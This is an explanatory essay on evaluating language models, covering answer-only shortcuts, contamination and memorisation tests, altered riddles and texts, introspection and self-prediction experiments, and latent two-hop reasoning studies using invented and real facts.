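If a model can pick the right option without seeing the question, whether that undermines its score depends on what the score is meant to show. One of the Ukrainian questions asks which acts a person under 14 may perform independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one of the wrong ones is "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first uses the language of the Civil Code, so a model that picks it without the question may well be using knowledge of Ukrainian law. That is evidence that the model knows some law, but not that it can apply the law to a question.

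Cruder cues don't help much on this exam. Always picking the option with the most words scores 30.1%, and searching for the options in 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws scores below chance.

In their 2025 experiments, Balepur and colleagues studied 180 pieces of reasoning that three models wrote before answering ARC items. Some strategies were shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones, noticed what several had in common, or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question and picked the right answer, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong answer.

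In one question, the choices for what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model picked the glass bottle.

This evidence is limited because the reasoning a model writes may not be how it reached its answer. A model could also "guess" a question correctly because it saw that question in training. Balepur and colleagues ran several checks on the written reasoning but still treat it only as soft evidence. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice questions, offers some independent support for separating shortcuts from other ways of answering correctly without the question. Models were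 much more accurate on questions they could also answer from the options alone, but slightly less accurate on questions where the toolkit detected a shortcut.

A test that hides the question can also miss shortcuts. On LEXam, a benchmark of law exams, Ovcharov found only chance accuracy with the question hidden, because every option was a combination like "i and iii" that referred to statements in the question. This result rules out shortcuts in the options, but not in the statements. Similarly, if the right option on our biology test tends to repeat a rare word from the question, a model can exploit the match only when it sees both the question and the options.

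A high blind score also doesn't show that a model relies on the same cues when it can read the question. On a sample of the filtered Ukrainian questions, GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% blind and 95.8% when it could see everything. We can't treat the 44-point difference as a measure of its understanding, because it may have answered many of the same questions in a different and better way once it could read them.

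Chandak and colleagues recommend hiding the options instead. The model answers in its own words, and a second model checks whether the answer matches the reference answer. For hard mathematics problems, they compared this method with a reliable automatic check of the same free answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, even a matching model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. Multiple-choice scoring reached 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems that the model couldn't solve without seeing the options.

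### Sorting questions by familiarity

To look for contamination in medical exams, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, showed 12 models the answer options for 2,576 questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of them. When the models took the exams normally, they averaged 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest, a gap of 7.4 points. When they had to answer without options, they averaged 62.9% and 48.4%, a gap of 14.5 points.

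Familiarity therefore seems to help, but probably not much. If the whole 7.4-point gap came from memory, and a model could reconstruct 26.8% of the questions, memory would add about 0.268 × 7.4 ≈ 2 points to its total score. The true figure could be higher, because a model may remember an answer without being able to reconstruct the question. It could also be lower, because the models may have inferred some of the questions from the options, as LLaMA-2 apparently did on ARC. Easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct, which would produce a gap without any memorisation.

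Nananukul and Kejriwal also compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. They found that the larger model could reconstruct the questions that only it got right less often than its questions in general, by 6.5 points on average. This doesn't fit the idea that larger models do better by remembering more of the test. But the smaller model got all of these questions wrong, so they are probably harder than average, and harder questions may also be harder to reconstruct. Nananukul and Kejriwal sensibly treat the result as supporting evidence only.

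### Altering the question

Difficulty is much less of a problem when we compare two versions of the same question. The most informative alterations make recall and reasoning lead to different answers. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days, and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse's name. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still says Friday is the horse's name has probably responded to how the question looks.

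*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 such pairs. The models solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, they had looked for a trick. A group of 100 people solved only 50.5% of the genuine riddles but 80.5% of the altered ones.

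To measure memorisation, the researchers gave the models the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to answer the genuine version correctly (an odds ratio of 1.43) and the less likely it was to answer the altered one correctly (0.76). For a model that would otherwise be right half the time, these ratios correspond to a 59% and a 43% chance of being right. If the memorised riddles were simply easier, or the models that remembered them were better overall, both ratios should have been above 1. The opposite effects are the study's best evidence that memory itself was involved.

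The comparison with people is less convincing. Most of the riddles had probably appeared many times in the models' training data, while few of the participants seem to have known them, and the researchers excluded answers from those who did. People who know the riddle about the horse called Friday might also answer an altered version too quickly. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, so the results don't show how well they would do with one. The drop in performance varied between models and was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

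When a test is altered so that recall usually gives wrong answers, the baseline should be the score from recall alone, not chance. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, for instance by making + mean multiplication. Without examples of the new rules, GPT-5 had no way to tell that anything had changed, so it gave the ordinary answers. It still scored 19.8%, because some answers are the same under both sets of rules, as with 2 + 2. On problems without such coincidences, no model scored above 0.4%. Since recall alone gives about 20% on this test, a score of 25% would be weak evidence that a model was following the new rules. GPT-5 reached 87.7% after seeing 512 examples, which recall can't explain.

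Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, altered whole documents. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each text by replacing names, dates and numbers, using rules that kept events in order and totals consistent with their parts. A model that works only from the text should do equally well on the original and fictitious versions.

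All nine models did worse on the fictitious texts. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the text, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to these questions on the fictitious texts were the real answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that was six or seven of 325 errors. The real answers should appear often among the errors if the models were skipping the reasoning and recalling them, so Tighidet and colleagues conclude that direct recall is not the main way memory affects these models.

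That conclusion is well supported for the fictitious texts but less so for the real ones. A text about an invented space programme doesn't mention Apollo, so it contains little that would trigger a memory of the real one. A model could recall the answer when it recognises the subject and otherwise work from the text. It would do somewhat better on the real texts and almost never give real answers to questions about the fictitious ones, which is what Tighidet and colleagues found.

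When they also tried replacing only some of the names and numbers, accuracy fell as the share replaced rose toward half, then partly recovered as the text became fully fictitious. This suggests that memory lowers accuracy most when familiar names appear alongside claims that contradict what the model has learned. Counting how often models give the real-world answer to questions about these mixed texts would test recall more directly.

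### What a drop proves

If accuracy falls after an alteration, and the fall is too large to be luck, something that the alteration changed had been helping the model. This was not necessarily a memory of the answer.

A model may do worse on an altered question because the new question is harder. Suppose we change "Which part of a cell makes most of its ATP?" to ask about mature red blood cells, which have no mitochondria. The right answer is then the cytosol, the fluid inside the cell, instead of the mitochondrion. A model that still answers "mitochondrion" may well be repeating a stored answer. One that answers "cell membrane" may have noticed the change but not known the extra fact that the new question requires. We can therefore learn more from the kind of error a model makes than from how much its accuracy drops.

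A new task can also be hard for more than one reason. In the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, Qwen2.5 72B scored 51.3% when it had to infer the new rule of arithmetic from 512 examples, but 81.7% when the prompt stated the rule and gave no examples. Much of its difficulty came from inferring the rule, not from setting aside ordinary arithmetic.

Unfamiliar names and numbers might make a text harder to follow even for a model that never uses its memory. *MemoReason* partly checks this with questions that have the same answer in both versions of the text. On the reasoning questions of this kind, only three of the nine models did significantly worse with the fictitious version. So unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although these questions may also depend less on the details that changed.

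A tester can even create a drop in accuracy by altering only the questions the model got right. Suppose our model got 155 biology questions right because it knew 40 of the answers and guessed the other 115. If it knows the 40 facts just as well in their new form and guesses again on the other 115, it will get about 69 of the altered questions right. Its accuracy on these questions falls from 100% to 44%, although memorised wording played no part. Altering all 500 questions avoids this mistake.

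An unchanged score is also ambiguous, because the altered question may have its own close match in the training text. For most models, nobody outside the developer can check this, so some researchers train models on invented facts instead.

### Predicting one's own answers

People also cite above-chance accuracy as evidence that a model can observe its own internal states. They argue that a model that correctly predicts its own behavior must have some access to the process that produces that behavior.

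Suppose that the biology model predicts, for each of the 500 questions, whether it will answer correctly, and 75% of its predictions are right. That is 25 points better than a coin toss, but only six points better than predicting failure every time, because the model gets 69% of the questions wrong. Those six points could come from knowing which questions most models find hard, which an outsider could also know. To show access to its own states, the model has to be more accurate than a predictor that has the same outside information about it.

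In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues tested whether a model could predict its own behavior better than another model could. They trained one model to predict features of its own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of its output, and trained a different model on the same facts about the first model's behavior. The first model predicted itself better. They concluded that it had privileged access, meaning information about itself that the other model could not get from its training.

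Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that the two models may differ in other ways. For example, if they learned from different text, the second may predict the first poorly even if neither can observe its own states. A fairer comparison would use a second model almost identical to the first.

Song and colleagues therefore compared 21 open models, including copies of the same model that started training from different random numbers. As in Hu and Frank's experiments on grammar, they measured each model's preference between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence in two ways. One used the probabilities of the two sentences:

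Δ_direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The other measure, Δ_meta, used the probabilities of the model's possible replies to a question about the sentences' grammar. If a model's replies draw on its own preferences, its Δ_meta should follow its own Δ_direct more closely than it follows the Δ_direct of a near copy.

Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. After they accounted for how similar two models were, a model's replies predicted its own preferences no better than they predicted another model's. An experiment on choosing the next word in a text gave the same result.

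These findings don't directly contradict those of Binder and colleagues, who trained their models to predict themselves, which Song and colleagues did not do. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that other models, such as larger closed ones, might do better. But their findings show that Binder's rival model was too easy to beat. A good next test would be to train a model and a near copy of it to predict the model's behavior, then check whether the model still predicts itself better than the copy does.

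*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a similar objection to tests whose correct answers come from the model's own activations. Ji-An and colleagues had used a model's activations to calculate a score for each sentence in a set, then labelled the sentences by score. After seeing some labelled sentences, the model labelled new ones with above-chance accuracy. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do about as well using only the numbers that represent the words before the model's first layer. The model may therefore have classified the sentences from their words, without observing its own states.

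In one version of the test, the labels reflected whether a sentence described something unethical. Singh and colleagues shuffled these labels before working out which direction in the activations to score. The resulting labels still came from the model's activations but no longer had an obvious meaning, and the model's accuracy fell close to that of always giving the most common label.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test by Lindsey, of Anthropic, in which researchers add a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. They included trials where they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B, which had appeared to detect injections, also reported them in these trials. When it had to distinguish a change to the prompt from a change to its activations,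 it performed near chance. It may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on the Claude model that Lindsey had used, so their results show a weakness in the test but don't establish whether Claude can detect injections.

They express the requirement for privileged access using mutual information. For an input t, activations h(t) and a label y, I(t; y) should be low and I(h(t); y) should be high. Ordinary processing can't meet both conditions if they are taken literally, because a model with fixed weights computes h(t) from t, so h(t) can't carry more information about y than t does. The requirement makes better sense if it concerns how much an observer could work out from the input with limited computation. Lindsey's test is different because the injected pattern isn't in the input.

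Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A model uses its own activations to classify a film review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They reserve the word for a second-order process whose input is a representation of another computation in the same model. Some philosophers accept a weaker kind of self-knowledge that comes from the same sort of inference we use to understand other people, but a model could have that without observing its internal states.

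Even a model that beat a near copy at predicting its own answers might simply be running the hypothetical prompt through the same network that would answer it, as Binder and colleagues recognised. It would then predict its answer by producing it, without observing any of the states that led to it.

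## Training on invented facts to rule out recall

Researchers who train a model on invented facts know exactly what the model has read about those facts. Many use them to build two-hop questions, whose answers depend on two facts linked by an unnamed item, called the bridge entity. In the earlier question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the bridge entity is John Lennon, and a model could have simply recalled the answer.

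Suppose instead that a researcher invents two people, Russ and Hay, and a city called Showing. One training document states that Russ is married to Hay, another states that Hay was born in Showing, and no document mentions both Russ and Showing. If the model answers that Russ's spouse was born in Showing, it can't have retrieved this answer, because nobody ever wrote it down. One right answer could be luck. But if the model beats chance over hundreds of such questions without writing out any reasoning, that is strong evidence of latent reasoning, provided that three premises hold:

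- No co-occurrence: the person and the answer never appear together in the training text.
- No guessable answers: a model that doesn't know the bridge entity can't beat the assumed chance level.
- No leaks: the wording of the question, the training text and the marking don't give the answer away.

### The experiment with invented spouses

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran this test in *The Two-Hop Curse* with 693 triplets like Russ, Hay and Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, by training them further on a small set of new text.

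For 450 of the triplets, the training text contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once directly and once with written reasoning. These examples gave the models a chance to learn to join facts. For the other 243, the training text contained only the two single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. They wrote each question and answer in 30 ways, which makes (450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

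The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also answered most of the test questions when they could write out the middle step, so they had learned the facts in a usable form. When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was at chance, and Llama 3 8B got none right.

Accuracy alone could have missed some partial knowledge, so the researchers also measured the loss on the right answers:

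loss = −ln p(right answer)

If a model assigns equal probability to 243 cities, its loss is ln 243 ≈ 5.5, and it gets about one question in 243 right by guessing. If it can rule out half the cities on each question, it gets about two right, which is too small a change to notice, but its loss falls by ln 2 ≈ 0.7, which is easy to detect. For the two models whose loss they could measure, Balesni and colleagues found nearly the same loss on the right answers as on answers drawn at random from other test questions. So these models didn't give the right city a higher probability than the others.

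The researchers also tried to make the models store the first fact of each pair in earlier layers than the second, and to train the activations directly to represent the bridge entity. Neither method helped. They concluded that language models lack a general ability to combine separately learned facts without writing out the intermediate step. They compared this failure to the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn that B is A, and suggested that both might be fundamental limitations.

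### Both facts in one document or prompt

Llama 3 8B did better when both facts about a triplet always appeared in the same training document. But this setup breaks the first premise. Balesni and colleagues point out that the model can then learn to predict Showing directly from Russ. A model that remembered only which city shared a document with Russ would get every question right, so success here is not evidence that the model joined the two facts.

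The researchers also tried separating the two facts with facts about other triplets. If a document covers four triplets, a model that picks at random from its four cities will score 25%, which is the blind baseline. With ten extra triplets, accuracy fell to chance, but the loss was still lower than on shuffled answers. A model could get this lower loss just by giving the 11 cities in the document higher probability.

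Another way to bring the facts together is to put them in the prompt, with no fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B got some two-hop questions right when the prompt contained 11 triplets in random order. Picking a city at random from the prompt would score about 9%. Recall from training can't explain a score above that, but the model only has to combine facts from the prompt, not retrieve them from memory.

Even that is hard for some models. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters. The test gave each model three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked it to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%, and no model reliably beat this. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers came closest, at about 50%, the score expected from knowing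 a quarter of the answers and guessing the rest. They lost most of this advantage when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. Llama 3 8B Instruct, unlike these models, had been further trained to act as an assistant, so the two results are compatible.

### One invented fact and one real one

In a later version of their paper, Balesni, Korbak and Evans added an experiment in which the bridge entity was real. They might teach Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favorite programming language is Scala, then ask who created that person's favorite language. The model had to combine the new fact with one it had learned in pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text. It recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the facts from pretraining, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing any reasoning.

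In this case the first premise still holds, but the second is doubtful because some real answers are easy to guess. A model with no information about an invented person can still guess that the bridge where they work is in London. The person's name may also help, since someone called Virtanen is more likely than most people to come from Finland.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured this baseline on 1,380 questions from the same benchmark. Before any training on the invented facts, Llama 3 8B got 8% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 9%. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama got 17% and Qwen got 11%. Llama's nine-point gain is substantial, but Qwen's two-point gain could easily be noise, especially as the 1,380 questions depend on only 360 taught facts.

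Even these baselines may be too low. After fine-tuning, a model has learned which bridges the invented people work at, so it could guess the location of any one of them. Comparing the loss on right and shuffled answers is a better check, as long as answers are shuffled only among questions of the same type. Otherwise a model can beat the shuffled baseline just by predicting a year when the answer should be one. The later version reports a much lower loss on right answers than on shuffled ones.

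The third premise can fail in less obvious ways. In another experiment, Shi taught models false facts about real people and things, such as that a Russian skater is a citizen of Latvia, then asked 213 two-hop questions that depended on them. Qwen2.5-7B answered 30% correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. But for 31 of the questions, the training text happened to contain the answer, in phrases like "University of Paris". Without these questions its score was 21%, so it must have got about 26 of the 31 right, compared with about 38 of the other 182.

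Giving credit for any reply that contains the answer can also reward written-out reasoning, since a model might write down the bridge entity first and then work from it. When Shi rejected such replies on the questions about invented people, scores fell only slightly, from 17% to 15% for Llama and from 11% to 10% for Qwen.

The experiment with real bridge entities changed the researchers' conclusion. In the later version of the paper, they dropped "curse" from the title and concluded that language models can do latent two-hop reasoning, and that the earlier failures may partly reflect an artificial way of teaching facts. This conclusion is more defensible, because one real success is enough to refute a general inability. Still, 20% is a low score for a model that knew almost all the first facts and about two-thirds of the second.

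### A hundred thousand invented people

Fine-tuning adds a few new facts to a model that has already learned many others. To avoid this prior knowledge, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and a birth city, plus one friend and one enemy. The researchers split the people into two halves and chose each person's friend and enemy from that person's own half.

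A model with 124 million parameters, trained on biographies that contained only single facts, answered about 97% of single-fact questions correctly, but only about 1% of questions that combined two facts, such as "When was X's friend born?" Versions with up to 774 million parameters did no better on the two-fact questions.

The researchers then added joined sentences to the pretraining text, but only about people in the first half. They fine-tuned the models on questions about three-quarters of that half, then tested the models on the remaining quarter and on the second half.

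| Joined sentences in pretraining | Two-hop accuracy, first half | Two-hop accuracy, second half |
|---|---|---|
| Friend named: "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" | 2% | 2% |
| Friend not named: "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds | 68% | 1% |
| Both kinds, plus versions in a structured data format | 76% | 1% |

The 76% could reflect recall rather than reasoning. Karmim and colleagues kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but they don't describe keeping sentences that state the answers out of pretraining, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". If those sentences were there, the model could have learned "friend's birth city" as one more attribute of Marcus and answered the two-hop question without using any fact about Delia Crane.

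This would also explain why naming the friend didn't help. In that format the model can predict Ashford from Delia Crane, so it never has to connect Ashford with Marcus. Three-hop questions, such as the birthday of a friend's enemy, stayed at 1–2% in every condition, although a third hop also makes a question harder in itself.

Two further results support the same conclusion. In the condition where the model scored 76%, it could name a person's friend only 60% of the time. If it had to identify the friend to answer, it should have scored below about 60%, apart from a few lucky guesses. It also scored below its overall accuracy, at 60%, on the two-hop questions for which it could give both single facts, even though having both facts should make them easier to combine.

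These figures need some caution because Karmim and colleagues also report 99% accuracy on single facts in this condition. That can't be the average over eight kinds of fact if two of them are at 60%, since the average could then be at most 90%. A model may also represent a friend internally without being able to produce the full name. But the researchers suspect that the models learned associations specific to each person rather than a reusable way of joining facts, and that seems the best explanation of the 76%.

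### Can small models join facts at all?

A better test gives a model practice at joining facts but withholds particular combinations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, using 40,000 single facts about 2,000 invented entities. They built joined examples from 95% of the facts and taught the other 5% only as single facts. A small model trained from scratch eventually answered withheld combinations of facts from the 95% perfectly, so it had learned to join facts it had never seen joined.

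But the model failed whenever the second fact was one of the 5%. When only the first fact had not been joined with another before, the model improved later in training.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that when a model recalls a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn that answer into output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, and the upper layers must then look up a second fact about it. They can do so only if training has taught them that fact in a form they can use. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how much small models can store. Its results suggest that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but not if it can write out the middle step.

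On this account, the failure with invented spouses is unsurprising, because no training example used "Hay was born in Showing" as a second step. Pretraining text, however, may well have trained Llama to use its knowledge of Scala in that way. This is speculative, because nobody has checked which real facts appeared in joined contexts in Llama's pretraining text.

If the same layers run twice, the model can use its one copy of each fact for both steps. Zhang and colleagues ran the layers twice and raised accuracy from near chance to 97% when the second fact had not appeared in any training example that joined two facts, and to 84% when neither fact had.

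Zhang and Chen (2026) used a stricter test in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, in which the bridge entity had never served as a bridge in training. A standard model and a looped one, which runs its layers twice, both scored at most 1.2%. The looped model was trained on only two to four joined examples per single fact, compared with about seven in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and Chen note that looped models can succeed when trained on many more joined examples.

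They also designed models that pass the bridge entity to the second run in the same form as an input word. The two best versions reached nearly 100% accuracy when trained to predict only the answers. When trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, one version failed completely, and the other's accuracy rose to an average peak of 78% and then declined.

Whether small models fail therefore depends heavily on the model's design, the number of joined examples and the training target. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) also found that small models can learn to join facts without writing out the steps, but the data they need grows exponentially with the number of hops. The spouse experiment had 450 worked triplets, and each bridge entity appeared in only one joined question. That may be too few examples to make joining facts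 easier to learn than memorising the answers.

### Does fine-tuning store facts in the wrong form?

The main objection to this method is that facts learned in fine-tuning, or by a small network, may be stored differently from facts that a large model learns through repeated exposure in pretraining. Some large models answer many two-hop questions about real facts without written reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to do so.

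Shi provides the best evidence for this objection. After learning a changed fact, such as a person's new citizenship, the models could state it 97–100% of the time. But they correctly answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions that depended on such changes, compared with 51–55% of the same questions about the original facts.

According to Shi, fine-tuning teaches a model to produce the word "Japan" when asked for someone's country, but doesn't make the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" produce the activations that the word "Japan" normally does. The second step needs those activations. Shi therefore added a term to the training loss:

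L_read = ‖h(description) − e(entity)‖² / ‖e(entity)‖²

Here h is the activation vector the model computes for a description of the bridge entity, and e is the one the original model computes for the entity's name. Reducing this term moves h towards e. The training data contains no two-hop questions.

With the new term, the models answered 62–71% of the questions about changed facts. On the questions about invented people with real bridge entities, Llama's accuracy rose from 17% to 49% and Qwen's from 11% to 41%. Both models scored about 67% when the question named the bridge entity, so they could already do the second step on most questions. Ordinary fine-tuning had made them look much worse at joining facts than they were.

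This doesn't fully explain the failure with invented spouses, because Shi always used bridge entities that the model already knew. A model has no existing representation of Hay for new training to copy. Some evidence also favors fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues note that their models could use the new facts in written reasoning, and that other researchers have found the reversal curse in pretrained knowledge as well. Facts from the two kinds of training must therefore have something in common, but a partial difference could still be enough to make a direct answer fail.

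### Spurious success and spurious failure

A test of whether a model can join facts can mislead in two ways. The model may answer correctly without joining the facts, for example because it has read the answers (a spurious success). Or it may be able to join facts but fail because of how researchers taught or tested them (a spurious failure).

Let s be the probability that a model that can't join facts passes the test anyway, and f the probability that a model that can join them fails. By Bayes' rule, a result changes the odds that the model can join facts as follows:

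odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − f)/s

odds after a failure = odds before × f/(1 − s)

Suppose a model that can't join two invented facts has a 1% chance of passing the test (s), and a model that can join them has a 50% chance of failing it (f). A pass then multiplies the odds that the model can join facts by 50, but a failure only cuts them by about half. If we started out thinking both possibilities equally likely, we should be 98% sure that the model can join facts after a pass, and still give it a 34% chance after a failure.

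Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability being tested. On a test with well-known real facts, a model with the ability might pass 90% of the time, and a model without it might pass 50% of the time by recalling the answers. A pass then raises the probability that the model has the ability only from 50% to 64%, while a failure lowers it to 17%. With invented facts, the two pass rates might be 50% and 10%, so a pass raises the probability to 83%, while a failure lowers it only to 36%. These numbers are made up, but they show why passing a test with invented facts can be much stronger evidence of the ability than passing one with real facts, while failing it can be much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

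Changes that reduce one error often increase the other. Putting both facts in the same document makes failure less likely, but lets the model learn the answer as a direct association. Keeping every invented fact in a separate document prevents this, but may deprive the model of the practice it needs to join them. Withholding only particular combinations, as Zhang and colleagues did, gives the model that practice without giving it the answers. But the model is then tested on facts it has practised joining in other combinations, so a pass doesn't show that it can do the same with a fact it has only just learned.

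## What deployed models answer without written reasoning

When a model fails to combine two invented facts, the cause may be the way it learned them. Testers can avoid this problem by using facts the model learned in pretraining, where they usually appeared many times and in many contexts. But nobody outside the developer knows exactly what the training data contained, so it is harder to rule out recall and guessing.

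### Making a model answer at once

Most current models write a chain of thought before they answer. If a model writes "Tesla died at 86" and then works from that, its reasoning isn't latent. Testers therefore turn the model's reasoning setting off or down and tell it to give only the answer. They may also show it examples of questions followed by bare answers, or write the opening words of its reply so that the answer has to come next.

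Testers then check that the model wrote no reasoning before its answer. The model's API usually reports how many reasoning tokens each reply used, and testers can discard any reply that used some. They can also mark a reply wrong if anything comes before the answer. A model that passes these checks has run its layers only once before it produces the first token of its answer.

The checks depend on the provider reporting reasoning tokens correctly. This matters for models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which has no setting that turns reasoning off. In the tests of Gemini described below, the tester wrote the start of each reply, limited replies to 20 tokens and counted any that came with reasoning as wrong. The tester still put the chance that unreported reasoning had greatly inflated the scores at slightly less than 10%. Gemini's near-chance score on four-hop questions is evidence against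 hidden reasoning, because a comparable model answered over 95% of them correctly when allowed to reason in writing.

Forcing an immediate answer can also make a model look worse than it is, because models trained to reason in writing rarely have to answer this way.

### Real facts with the shortcuts removed

Suppose someone asks a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics the year Scarlett Johansson was born, and it answers "United States". It may have recalled that she was born in 1984 and that Los Angeles hosted the 1984 games. But Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" must appear together in thousands of documents, and "United States" is a good guess for any question asking for a country.

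Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a dataset called SOCRATES to exclude both explanations. They started with about 100,000 two-hop questions made from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They couldn't search the training text of most models, so they searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections. They removed any question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document, under any of their names, which left 7,232 questions.

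To catch guesses, they also asked each model the question without its subject, which in this example would mean replacing Johansson with "the person". They left a question out of a model's score if the model answered both versions correctly, listed several candidates, or wrote the bridge entity before the answer. They also counted only questions for which the model knew both single facts, so that not knowing one of them couldn't explain a failure.

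Of the 41 models they tested, the best were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 8.4% of the remaining questions correctly, and GPT-4o, which answered 7.6%. With written reasoning, GPT-4o answered 92.8%. But the low scores without it hide a huge difference between types of question:

| Bridge entity | Example | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | The national anthem of the country where a given university is located | 82.6% | 84.5% |
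| Year | The winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a given person was born | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The overall scores are low mainly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions use a year as the bridge entity and only 166 use a country. With a more even mix, the same models would have looked far better at latent reasoning. The country scores are less certain because they come from at most 166 questions, most of which are about universities.

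Models scored about three times as high, on average, on a similar set of questions without the filters. Yang and colleagues also checked an older two-hop dataset about celebrities and found that the subject and the answer appeared together in at least one public document for 85% of its questions.

They couldn't guarantee that their filter had caught every subject–answer pair in the training text of closed models. For OLMo 7B, a small open model, they could check every training sequence in order. They found 13 questions that it answered correctly at some point in training although it had never seen the subject and the answer together. In 12 of the 13 cases, it learned the single facts before it began to answer the two-hop question. Only 13 of the 110 usable questions met this standard, but recall of the subject–answer pair can't explain those correct answers.

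So by 2024 there was good evidence that some models could combine some facts without writing out their reasoning. Yang and colleagues suggest that models do better when a country links the two facts because pretraining data more often contains facts about countries together, or already combined. That seems plausible, since people often write about a university and the laws or customs of its country, but hardly anyone has a reason to connect a person's birth year with that year's Nobel laureate.

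### Two and three hops in newer models

A more recent dataset contains questions that almost nobody would have had a reason to write down. One example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Several other explanations for a right answer are unlikely here:

- The model guessed. The dataset's designer chose question templates with many possible answers, so always giving the most common answer to a template would score under 5%.
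- The model recalled the pair. Texts about Tesla have little reason to mention radon, and certainly not as the element that matches Tesla's age at death.
- The question has only one real hop. The phrase "17th US president" is so common that a model may treat it as another name for Andrew Johnson. The designer avoided phrases like this, and "the age at which Tesla died" isn't a common name for 86.
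- The model wrote out the middle step. Only replies that began with the answer counted.

A model can still answer correctly from partial knowledge under this design. If it knows only that Tesla lived into his eighties, it can guess among ten elements and be right 10% of the time. The designer also relied on judgment to keep the facts unrelated, and did not search documents for pairs as Yang and colleagues had done.

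To see whether extra computation would help, the tester also added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These filler tokens carry no information about the question.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

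GPT-4's scores could easily come from guessing and partial knowledge, but Gemini's could not. To score 60% just by eliminating options, Gemini would need to narrow them to fewer than two per question on average, which would nearly amount to knowing the bridge entity. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Opus 4 outscored its successor, Opus 4.5, so newer models weren't always better.

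It is surprising that filler helps at all, because it gives a model more token positions at which the same layers can compute in parallel, but no more layers to run one after another. Repeating the question several times helped about as much, so the content of the extra tokens seems to make little difference. We can't determine from the scores alone what the models compute at these positions.

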